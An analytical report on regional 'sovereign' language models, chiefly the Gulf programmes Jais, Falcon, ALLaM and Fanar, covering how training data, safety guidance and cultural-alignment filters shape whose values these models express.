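# Regional sovereign language models: whether pooled efforts succeed and whose values they encode

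## What a sovereign regional model is and where its values come from

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous collection of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to answer questions, translate, draft letters and write code. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable models. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada come closest among companies elsewhere, but both fall short of the computing threshold for a frontier model under Californian law (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

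In recent years, governments, universities and companies have started building models for their own languages. Singapore pays for SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asia. The United Arab Emirates has Falcon and Jais, and institutions in Europe and Latin America are building models jointly. Sponsors usually promise that these models will handle the local language better and give answers that reflect local values. It is still unclear whether countries that pool their efforts can produce a model that people use, and whose values it would express. Those values depend on who carried out each step of the model's training.

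### How developers make a model, and where values enter

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes a vast body of text, predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights are adjusted slightly when a prediction is poor. Developers measure this work in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour on one AI chip. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse any kind of request.

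A team that cannot afford this can take somebody else's base model and train it further on text in the team's own language. This is called continued pretraining, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it questions with example answers, including refusals, and train it to reproduce them. In preference optimisation, they show it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and developers use a scoring rule to reward the good ones.

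Values can enter a model at every stage of its development. In pretraining, they come from the choice of text. A model trained mostly on English web pages picks up assumptions about family, religion and history that nobody chose to include. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) ask whether a system built entirely inside a country is still sovereign if its data reflect the norms and ideology of other countries. This is a practical concern because many languages lack enough text for a training run, and developers make up the shortfall with English.

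A team that continues pretraining an existing model inherits whatever that model already learned, and usually cannot find out what that was. Most models called open source are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the parameters but the training data stay secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe. Switzerland's public model is an exception, with weights, data and training code all published.

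The best evidence on post-training comes from a controlled experiment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share *p* of examples carrying the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained three small base models on them. They then counted how many of each model's answers matched the first group (n₁) and the second (n₂), and defined agreement as

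Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

On topics that the training covered, every model exaggerated the majority view. When 70 per cent of the examples came from one group, agreement with that group was above the 0.7 expected if the model had simply mirrored its examples. Answers on topics outside the training shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting the model reason before it answered removed most of the exaggeration but not the preference for the majority.

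Undoing the effect was harder than producing it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set brought even the most partisan versions back to about 0.5, but preference optimisation on a balanced set barely changed them. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning did not restore the balance with any mixture of examples. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the partisan models' output for ordinary tasks, and the smaller models acquired the preference even though that output contained no opinion questions. A regional team that uses a foreign chatbot to generate training examples may therefore pass that chatbot's values on to its own model.

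*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning set a model's stance on topics such as abortion, and that later preference optimisation on two popular public datasets hardly changed it. Both sets of experiments used small models, and Liu and colleagues' survey questions were American, so the results don't show how large the effect is for Thai or Arabic. But they suggest that whoever writes the first example answers has a disproportionate influence on a model's values, and that a later team has to target those values deliberately to change them.

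The last route is the instructions that an operator adds at deployment, which the model reads before each conversation. They cost little and are easy to change, but their effect depends on the earlier training. Liu and colleagues applied an override to running models without changing their weights. It flipped 58 per cent of answers in models trained throughout to be neutral, but only 2 per cent in models trained throughout towards the Republican side.

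### What "sovereign" means

Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but there is no global consensus on what AI sovereignty means, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) sort uses of the word by four older senses from political theory: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. For example, a law that keeps data in the country serves border control, and a model that gives the national account of a territorial dispute serves the exclusion of outside powers. Politicians tend to switch between these senses when they talk about sovereignty.

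Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N.

D, C, M and N stand for control over data, computing, models and norms. Each is between 0 and 1, and each government chooses its own weights. Control over models also depends on the product of D and C, so a country short of either data or chips will struggle to control its models. The formula captures well that sovereignty is a matter of degree, but it allows a country to score respectably on data and norms while a foreign company holds the only copy of its model.

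*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important systems under national law while keeping enough operational autonomy. It distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns who has jurisdiction over the data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where the machines are and who has access. A language model is sovereign in this sense if the country or region can run, inspect and change it without permission from another state or a foreign company.

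How a government gets its model largely settles the answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, set out the routes from renting to building; some of them draw on their own work on SEA-LION and on Apertus, the Swiss model. Applied to the main routes, the test gives roughly this:

| Route | Run | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent access over the internet | Only while the provider allows it | No | By instructions only |
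| License a private copy | While the licence lasts | Barely | Within the vendor's terms |
| License a closed base model and post-train it | While the licence lasts | Own training data only | Post-training |
| Adapt an open-weight base model | Yes | Weights, but seldom the original data | Yes, though the inheritance remains |
| Train from scratch | Yes, given chips | Yes | Yes |

### Four arrangements under one name

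Some states build models for themselves, as Switzerland did with Apertus and South Korea is doing through a government-sponsored contest for the best homegrown model. A state can also build for its region, as Singapore does with SEA-LION, whose languages include Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The neighbours may gain a useful model, but the government that pays for it is accountable to its own citizens.

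In a regional consortium, institutions from several countries share money, computing, data or staff. Latam-GPT and the European projects are examples, and their partners have to agree on what the model should refuse as well as who pays. Localisation is when a foreign company adapts its own model to one country's language, law and norms. OpenAI's work with the United Arab Emirates and Estonia is the usual example.

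Real projects do not always fit just one of these. In September 2026 the Saudi state-backed company Humain presented an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax, as Gordon reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (2026). France and Germany have a joint arrangement with Mistral and the software company SAP for public administration, with European data centres and a supervisory board of European nationals. This arrangement is procurement in most respects, though politically it looks like a consortium.

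### Why governments want one

Language quality is the easiest reason for building a sovereign model to check. Commercial models often do worse in minority languages because there is little data to train on. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bulgarian model BgGPT did better than ChatGPT and Llama on some school exams in December 2024, especially against models of its own size. Models change a lot in two years, so an advantage like this needs to be retested with every new global release.

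Cultural fit is harder to define. Yew and colleagues trace part of South Korea's effort to an answer in which GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between Korea and Japan. The Korean government does not accept that description. The answer counted as a cultural failing because it departed from the government's official position, which need not match its people's values.

The fear of losing access became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign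 by necessity?*, note that allied governments got no warning and that international access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that Washington might deny access to GPS was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo.

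Another motive is industrial policy. Gordon writes that sovereignty in the Middle East and much of Asia is mostly about developing local industry, whereas Europeans care more about keeping personal data at home. India has put about $1.14 billion into its national AI mission, and Brazil has set aside $200 million for a national language model.

These aims have different requirements, so a model can meet one and fail completely at another. A government that fears being cut off needs the model's weights on machines it controls, whatever values the model has. A government that wants cultural fit needs influence over post-training and could, in principle, rent the rest.

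### Sovereignty sold as a service

The main sceptical reply is that the companies selling countries independence are the same suppliers those countries depend on. Yew and colleagues reviewed the marketing of the large technology companies. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, a definition that leaves out who designed the chips. Its guide to building sovereign models features its own software toolkit. The toolkit is open source, but production use requires a licence that starts at 4,500 dollars per chip per year. OpenAI has used the language of sovereign AI for a computing project in Norway. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds to Europeans, and in 2025 the French digital minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing".

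Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil companies that once ran Middle Eastern oil fields. Those companies also talked of partnership, and they trained local staff to operate the machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. They admit the parallel is imperfect, since oil companies came to take a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. It fits best where a country rents access to a model, and much less well where the country already holds the weights. A supplier can stop selling chips or withhold the next version, but it cannot take back weights the country has stored.

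A country that relies on such files does not give up much on general measures. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag in 2026 at four months, and its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks. However, general scores are a poor guide to ability in Lao or Khmer. The best free base model is also Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future models just as Washington restricted Fable.

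For some uses the lag hardly matters. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which small models on locally controlled machines performed about as well as large ones on well-defined administrative tasks. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company that trained a Cantonese model for around 250,000 dollars, also told Gordon that governments do not need the most powerful models, though he has a commercial interest in that view.

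### Five questions for every case

Since the label settles so little, it is better to put the same five questions to each project.

1. Who pays? Bondarenko and colleagues found state budgets, companies, European grants and mixtures of these. The payer can decide whether there is a second version.
2. Who owns the weights, and has the owner published them? Anyone with a copy of published weights can go on running the model after the project ends.
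3. Which base model did the team use, if any? The answer shows what it inherited and who could withhold the next release.
4. Who wrote the post-training data? Local writers, translators of an English dataset and a foreign chatbot will give the model different habits, even in the same language.
5. Who can change the model? This one needs asking more than once. Singh and Sengupta warn that later updates, training on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually bring foreign dependence back into a model that started out sovereign.

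## Jais: an Arabic model built from scratch in Abu Dhabi

Jais is a family of Arabic and English language models named after the highest mountain in the United Arab Emirates. Three partners have built it since 2023: Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42; Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in the UAE; and Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips. At the launch, the partners said Jais would bring the advantages of generative AI to the Arabic-speaking world (MBZUAI, *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*, 2023).

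Cerebras supplied the computing power and some of the engineers who ran the training. It had worked with G42 to build a supercomputer, Condor Galaxy 1, and the team used 16 of its machines for the final run of the first model. Inception collected Arabic news from the web and publishes the finished weights. MBZUAI's researchers made example answers in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic and wrote several of the tests.

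| Release | Largest model | Starting point | Text used in training | Arabic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 13 billion parameters | From scratch | 395 billion tokens | 116 billion, with repeats |
| August 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 2, from the US company Meta | 370 billion further tokens | 330 billion |
| December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | About 2.2 trillion tokens | 624 billion |

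### Why an Arabic model contains so much English

Over 400 million people speak Arabic, but there is far less Arabic text to train on than English. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe gathering 55 billion tokens of Arabic for the first model, which has 13 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or about 260 billion for a model of this size. The team machine-translated another 18 billion tokens from English Wikipedia and English books, then went through the whole Arabic collection 1.6 times, for a total of 116 billion. To make up the shortfall, they added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code, which was included mainly to improve the model's logical reasoning.

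Adding English could have made the model worse at Arabic, so the team first trained trial models of 590 million to 30 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two languages and measured how well each predicted unseen Arabic text. English made the smallest models worse at Arabic but helped those with 6.7 billion parameters or more. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. Larger models seem to have enough capacity to apply what they learn in one language to the other. There is probably a limit, since Sahu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ten times as much English made results worse.

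This solved the shortage of text, but it somewhat weakened the promise that the model would reflect local values. English made up 59 per cent of the first model's training text, and about a quarter of the distinct Arabic text had been translated from English.

For Jais 2, the team had much more Arabic text and trained on a mixture of 28 per cent Arabic, 40 per cent general web text, 20 per cent mathematics, 10 per cent code and 2 per cent synthetic text, according to the Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026). It also compared three collections of English web pages and chose the one that raised Arabic scores most. In a trial of mixtures for the last tenth of training, one with 80 per cent Arabic gave the best Arabic score, 43.0, but the team chose one with 20 per cent Arabic and 40 per cent mathematics, which scored 42.7 in Arabic and did slightly better in English. The differences are small enough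 to be noise, but the choice suggests that the team wanted a good general assistant as well as an Arabic specialist.

### A vocabulary that fits Arabic

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into words or pieces of words, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a sample of text, starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while Arabic words stay split into several.

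This matters because the model does roughly the same amount of work for each token. Suppose an Arabic word takes 4 tokens on average in an English-centred vocabulary and 1.5 in an Arabic one. A text of 1,000 words is then 4,000 tokens long in the first and 1,500 in the second, and the ratio of costs is

4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7.

Sahu and colleagues built the Jais vocabulary from equal amounts of Arabic and English. They measured 1.05 tokens per Arabic word with it, compared with 4.17 with the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For English, the Jais vocabulary used 1.01 tokens per word and GPT-2's used 1.10. Using fewer tokens per word lets the model process more text at once. The first Jais trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, which hold about 1,950 Arabic words in its own vocabulary but only about 490 in GPT-2's.

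A team that adapts another developer's model also inherits its vocabulary. According to Inception's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models* (2024), the developers doubled Meta's vocabulary for the 2024 models based on Llama 2 so that it would split Arabic words into fewer pieces. Jais 2 has a new vocabulary of about 150,000 entries. Arabic made up the largest part of the text sample used to build it, but the team included French, Hindi and other languages so that it could add them later without starting again.

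### From Llama 2 back to scratch

The 2024 release consisted of 20 models in eight sizes. The *Jais Family Model Card* divides them into models trained from scratch and models adapted from Llama 2. The largest, Jais 70B, was adapted from Llama 2. Its further training included 330 billion tokens of Arabic, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI models*.

That shortcut gave disappointing results. On a set of Arabic exam questions that the team later used to test Jais 2, the adapted 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 per cent, while a 30-billion-parameter Jais model trained from scratch scored 63.8. Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out the same summer and had no special Arabic training from the Jais team, scored 71.6. The comparison was not controlled, because the models differ in data and age as well as method. But it shows that a new global model can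 quickly overtake a local adaptation of an older one.

The partners trained Jais 2 from scratch, so they were no longer bound by Meta's choices of data and architecture. They still relied on American hardware, using Cerebras machines both to train the model and to run the public chat service.

### Test results and evidence of use

The table compares the larger Jais 2 with the best other open-weight model above 13 billion parameters on each test. Qwen2.5 is from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Falcon-H1 is from a separate Emirati programme. All figures are percentages from the *Jais 2* report.

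| Test | Jais 2 70B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic exam-style questions (OALL2, six sets) | 79.4 | Llama 3.3 70B, 74.2 |
| Open-ended Arabic answers (AraGen) | 70.7 | Qwen2.5 72B, 62.6 |
| Arab culture, average of four tests | 69.6 | Qwen2.5 72B, 68.6 |
| Questions in Arabic dialects (one of those four) | 67.3 | Qwen2.5 72B, 71.6 |
| Islamic knowledge, average | 76.0 | Qwen2.5 72B, 76.3 |
| Interpreting dreams in the Arab tradition | 85.4 | Falcon-H1 34B, 62.3 |
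| English, average of twelve tests | 66.6 | Llama 3.1 70B, 69.5 |

The builders reported all of these scores themselves. The exam results deserve the most trust, since they came from the leaderboard's own evaluation system. AraGen is less independent. Three of its creators also worked on Jais 2, another AI model grades the answers, and the team used a version whose 279 questions were already public.

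Jais 2's largest leads come on tests that resemble its training data. The team drew its questions about dream interpretation from the same collection of traditional interpretations that it had prepared for training. In summarisation, Jais 2 scored 31 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, against 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Jais had trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it had learned the length and style of those summaries. The scores therefore don't show that it summarises Arabic three times as well as GPT-5.

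Jais 2 has only a small lead, or none, in the areas where it should have its clearest advantage. A general Chinese model answered dialect questions better and scored 54.6 per cent on Islamic inheritance law, against 39.1 per cent for Jais 2. Jais 2 did lead on general Islamic knowledge and on its developers' own test of jurisprudence.

The comparison models are also old. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the tables for exam questions, culture and safety leave out closed models. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored only 28.6 per cent on the exam questions, close to guessing, probably because the set-up did not suit models that reason before answering. Jais 2 was a strong open Arabic model for its generation, but these results do not show how it compares with the best models of late 2026.

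There is little evidence of how widely Jais 2 is used. The partners offer it as a standalone chat service on the web and on phones, and they report speeds of up to 2,000 tokens a second. An undated snapshot of Inception's *Jais-2-Family* page on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, shows what appear to be about 5,200 downloads of the 70-billion-parameter model and 4,300 of the smaller one. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one company can serve thousands of people from a single copy, and the count excludes people who use the app. Jais 2 can handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so users have to split up long reports and contracts.

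### What the builders taught Jais to refuse

The first Jais model learned much of its behaviour from foreign data. About 60 per cent of the 3.7 million Arabic examples used to train it for conversation were translated from English datasets, some of which ChatGPT had helped to write. The team added about 15,000 Arabic questions and answers on the UAE and the surrounding region, fewer than one in 200 of the total. For safety training, it used about 22,000 examples each in Arabic and English that paired questions on subjects such as self-harm and sexual violence with polite refusals.

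Jais 2 covers Arab politics in much more detail. The team wrote guidance for 30 kinds of risk and had a language model generate 116,000 question-and-answer pairs from it. Five of the risks are general, such as misinformation and malicious use. The other 25 are regional and account for about 66,000 pairs. They include electoral corruption, repression, minority rights, migrant labour, megaprojects, revolutions and assassinations. Many of the questions are deliberately accusatory, to teach the model to answer hostile questions safely.

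The published guidance allows the model to discuss some sensitive topics. On sovereignty disputes, it should be balanced, represent the country's legal and historical claims fairly and favour diplomacy. On social inequality, it should mention relevant government programmes and explain the reasons for policy, but also acknowledge marginalised groups' views when data support them. It must refuse if it cannot follow the guidance safely and accurately. In one sample answer about state control of the media in the Gulf, Jais 2 begins with the governments' case for national media and then reports the concerns of press-freedom organisations.

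The safety test favours governments more strongly. It has about 5,800 questions, and 22 native Arabic speakers wrote the regional ones. GPT-5 grades the answers against a list of criteria. For regional disputes, one criterion is that the answer be unbiased, and another is that it "confirm the country's narrative" and affirm its sovereign rights. An answer cannot easily meet both when two Arab states claim the same land, or when many citizens reject their government's account. As with South Korea's complaint about Dokdo, this treats the government's position as the culture's own.

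The builders also wrote deployment instructions in English and Arabic, and the two versions differ. Both tell the model not to produce hateful content or help with anything harmful or illegal. The English version also limits medical and legal advice. Only the Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural subjects, with short, general answers that avoid details and do not mention any parties or points of view. If the chat service uses these instructions as published, someone who asks about politics in Arabic will get a vaguer answer than someone who asks in English.

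On questions from a government perspective, the instructions raised the share of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers that GPT-5 judged safe from 88.7 to 99.1 per cent. Part of the gain probably comes from less specific answers, since an answer that names no party can hardly attack one. People who download the weights can run the model without the instructions, but people who use the app cannot.

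### Who had a say

The *Jais 2* report describes the model as made "in the Arab world for the Arab world". Its builders gathered material from well beyond the Emirates, including text in 17 varieties of Arabic, poetry from many periods and recipes from across the region. They also made about 2.3 million training examples in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, some of them by machine-translating English instruction sets. The specially collected dialect text comes to about 600 million tokens, roughly 0.1 per cent of the Arabic total, though ordinary web pages will have contributed more.

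The religious examples come from a narrower source, the website Islamweb. The team took about 150,000 questions and answers on Islamic law from the site and kept the scholars' citations and differences of opinion. Muslims in different countries follow different schools of law, and one site's editors cannot represent them all.

In preference optimisation, the final stage of training, an unnamed "frontier LLM" criticised Jais 2's answers to a set of questions and supplied better ones. This stage used over 200,000 pairs of answers, so some of the frontier model's values may have passed to Jais.

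No government or university from another Arab country appears among the developers, and the account of the safety data mentions no public consultation. Jais is therefore closer to a project by one state for its neighbours than to a regional consortium. Egyptians and Moroccans supplied much of the language, but institutions in the UAE and their American partner decided which answers counted as safe.

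Other countries can still adapt Jais to their own values. The licence allows commercial use and further training, although Inception asks for contact details before people download the larger model. A ministry in Cairo or Rabat could replace the safety examples with its own and run the model on its own machines. It could not inspect all the training data, though, because the report identifies the English web collection only as "Corpus 3". In January 2026 the same partners released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model that MBZUAI (2026) describes as open from its pretraining data onwards. They can therefore publish more than they have for Jais.

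## Falcon, ALLaM and Fanar: separate Gulf programmes for one language

Three Gulf states fund four separate families of models: Jais and Falcon in Abu Dhabi, ALLaM in Saudi Arabia and Fanar in Qatar. Yet a joint Arabic model should be easier to build than a joint European one. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and their schools, newspapers and governments use much the same formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic.

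| | Falcon | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Saudi Data and AI Authority, later the state-backed company Humain | Qatar Computing Research Institute |
| First technical paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Starting point | From scratch | Meta's Llama 2, and from scratch | From scratch and Google's Gemma 2; Gemma 3 since 2026 |
| Training text | 3.5 trillion tokens for the largest model | 1.2 trillion on top of Llama 2's 2 trillion, or 5.2 trillion from scratch | About 1 trillion, of which 410 billion Arabic; about 120 billion more for the 2026 model |

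### An Emirati model that learned from English

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, built Falcon from scratch. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes versions with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. The institute trained them mostly on web text, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. It published all three under a permissive licence, along with 600 billion tokens of its web data, and ranked the largest among the world's three best language models.

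That web text was mainly English, with some in other European languages. Abu Dhabi owned the weights and had chosen the data, but the model's language was not local, and there is little reason to think its values were. Falcon showed that an Emirati institute could train a very large model, but it did much less for people who wanted to use one in Arabic.

The largest version was also hard to run. It needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 for the middle version and 15 for the smallest (*A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models*, 2024). According to the review, this defeats one of the main purposes of an open model, which is to let people run it on ordinary computers.

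The institute released a specialised model, Falcon Arabic, in 2025. It later released a general model, Falcon-H1, which Jais 2 beat easily on dream interpretation.

The UAE also still relies on foreign suppliers, despite owning two model families. Singh and Sengupta note that it has partnered with Microsoft and the Emirati firm Core42, hoping to have the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, and OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT for the country.

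### ALLaM and Fanar: Arabic from the start

*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Saudi Data and AI Authority built an Arabic model from an existing one. The team added Arabic entries to the model's vocabulary and continued its training on a mixture of Arabic and English. They included translated text to help link the model's knowledge in the two languages. The model learned Arabic without losing its English.

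Bondarenko and colleagues report that 400 experts and 160 government bodies contributed to ALLaM. That gave the Saudi state many opportunities to influence the model, though these numbers don't show how it used them. In early 2025, outsiders could use ALLaM only through hosted services, but Humain has since published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter version trained from scratch. Humain now offers this Saudi-built model alongside the imported MiniMax model.

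Qatar's communications ministry sponsors Fanar. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 410 billion Arabic tokens, about three-quarters of it from web pages and 12 per cent from machine translation. The project's data partners were all Qatari: the broadcaster Al Jazeera, Qatar University, the national library and the Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) says that the second version of Fanar was built with "no dependency on external AI providers", but its main model is a further-trained version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The claim is fair when applied to running the model, since Google cannot switch off weights that the institute holds. But Qatar cannot inspect Gemma's training data, and it would need Google or another developer to release a better base model before it could upgrade Fanar in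 the same way.

The institute had only 256 Nvidia H100 chips for the whole project and judged that it could not afford to train a model of this size from scratch. It spent about 75,000 GPU-hours training copies of Gemma on three mixtures of text, then averaged the weights of the results:

θ = 0.6 θ₁ + 0.2 θ₂ + 0.2 θ₃

Here θ₁ is the copy trained only on hand-picked text, θ₂ the copy also trained on educational web pages, and θ₃ the copy trained largely on English pages paired with their Arabic translations. The average Arabic score rose from 63.3 to 66.6 per cent and the English score stayed at about 80, so most of Fanar's ability comes from Google.

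After post-training, Fanar did slightly better than Google's own Gemma assistant on Arabic exam questions (74.7 per cent against 72.2). It did worse on a mathematics test (81.0 against 88.6) and on the Qatari team's test of Arabic conversation (9.25 against 9.77). The team's work had a much larger effect on the model's answers about religion, family and social customs.

### How the Qatari team defined Arab values

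*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of these values. The paper describes a small model of the same name that checks Fanar's answers before users see them and scores each one separately for safety and cultural alignment.

The researchers began with answers that Fanar's users had flagged as contrary to Arab norms. They sorted the complaints into themes and expanded these into 27 topics, including polygamy, male guardianship, inheritance, abortion, apostasy, secularism, blasphemy and homosexuality. Language models wrote questions on each topic. Several models then answered under an instruction either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern traditions, including Christian and Jewish ones, or to apply Western liberal values such as personal autonomy and gender equality.

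Four language models, two from Alibaba and one each from Google and the Canadian company Cohere, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Two of them had generated some of those answers. The lowest score became the cultural score, and FanarGuard was trained to predict it. So although a Qatari team wrote the rules, how they applied to each answer depended on whichever foreign model scored it lowest.

The marking guide gives a 3 to an answer that weighs conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms" and a 5 to one that upholds religious, family and social expectations. In one published example, a user asks whether to keep away from parents who disapprove of the user's way of life. An answer saying this is acceptable counts as safe but culturally misaligned, as does a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum.

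Fatehkia and colleagues say they look for sharp contrasts between Arab and Western views and do not try to model differences among Arab societies. This makes the task manageable, but it treats an Arab's support for secular law or equal inheritance as a foreign opinion.

Fanar handles religious questions separately from other questions. In the first version, a program searched a library of Islamic texts for the 20 closest passages, picked the best four and told the model to answer from them. The second version sends questions to specialised tools for Islamic law, the Quran, prayer times, inheritance shares and zakat (obligatory alms). Whoever chooses the texts in the library has a lot of control over the religious answers and can change them without retraining the model.

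Fanar's ordinary post-training also relied heavily on foreign models. Models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral generated questions and answers, while models without safety training generated deliberately bad answers for Fanar to avoid. The institute can correct what it dislikes, and it regularly turns answers that users reject into new training pairs. But Liu and colleagues found that preferences can pass from one model to another even through examples that contain no opinions, so these corrections may miss some of the preferences Fanar has inherited.

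### What the tests found

To check the filter against human judgement, the FanarGuard team assembled 1,008 culturally sensitive questions. Five models answered 810 of them, most of which went to only one model, and people answered the other 198. Three raters scored the answers from 1 to 5. About 20 per cent of the answers from Fanar and ALLaM scored below 3, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the general models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Most of the questions came from complaints about Fanar, which probably made the test harder for it.

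Two of the three markers were in Egypt and one was in Sudan, so nobody from the Gulf took part. They agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.64 where 1 is perfect agreement. Their marks can't replace a survey of what people in Arab countries believe.

Abbas and colleagues later compared more models. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers on PalmX, a knowledge test, and the last gives the score on the institute's own cultural alignment test.

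| Model | Islamic knowledge | Arab culture | Cultural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2, 27B | 85.4 | 72.7 | 4.32 |
| ALLaM, 7B | 84.6 | 67.5 | 4.10 |
| Jais 2, 70B | 89.0 | 75.7 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 83.4 | 70.7 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 86.8 | 74.7 | 3.27 |

A model can score well on knowledge of Islam without deferring to it. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored higher on knowledge than Fanar or ALLaM but lowest of the five models on alignment. Jais 2 scored highest on knowledge and about the same as the American models on alignment.

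Fanar's lead deserves some suspicion, because the institute ran its own cultural test after each stage of training and could adjust the model in response. ALLaM had no such advantage, so its 4.10 is better evidence that a national programme can change a model's values. The low score for Jais 2 may partly reflect a disagreement between developers in Abu Dhabi and Doha about what a good answer is. The builders of Jais 2 often ask for balance or neutrality, which would earn only a middling mark under FanarGuard's guide.

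This evidence is a poor guide to how the models discuss their own governments. The 27 topics include Islamic statehood and the role of religious leaders, but not monarchy, elections, the press or migrant workers. The Jais 2 safety guidance covers several of the omitted subjects. A high cultural score for Fanar therefore doesn't show whether it answers questions about Qatar's rulers frankly, or at all.

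### Why the Gulf states did not pool

The simplest explanation for the separate programmes is that the Gulf states didn't need to pool their efforts. Countries usually form a consortium when none of them can afford the project alone. Singh and Sengupta's model of sovereignty suggests that Saudi Arabia and the UAE both care a great deal about control and have unusually loose budgets. Both governments also want an AI industry at home, which a shared institute in another country would not provide. Abu Dhabi also kept its own two programmes separate.

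Politics probably mattered too. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and demanded, among other things, that it close Al Jazeera. The dispute ended only in January 2021, about two years before the first Falcon models. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would probably have been reluctant to train a joint model on the archives of a broadcaster they had tried to shut down.

One good argument for separate programmes is that competing teams try different methods and learn from each other's papers. The Saudi and Qatari teams each built one model from scratch and another on a foreign base, and got opposite results. On Arabic exam questions, ALLaM scored 69.2 per cent when built from scratch and 66.9 when built on Llama 2, while Fanar scored 51.3 from scratch and 64.9 on Gemma 2. The results probably differed because Gemma 2 was a much stronger base than Llama 2 and the Saudis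 trained on more text. A single joint project might have tried only one approach.

Dialects are a weaker argument for separate programmes, because the programmes don't divide the work by dialect. Qatar's team built translation systems for Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, and the Jais team wrote examples in Egyptian and Moroccan. Spoken Arabic varies so much that people from distant countries may not understand each other, and *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025) notes that dialects remain difficult for ALLaM. A shared project could have assigned the work on each dialect to people who speak it.

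Law is a better reason for some separation. Tunisia bans polygamy, for example, while Qatar and Saudi Arabia allow it, so no single answer about taking a second wife is right in all three. But states can handle such differences with separate post-training or legal sources, without each collecting its own Arabic web pages and training its own base model.

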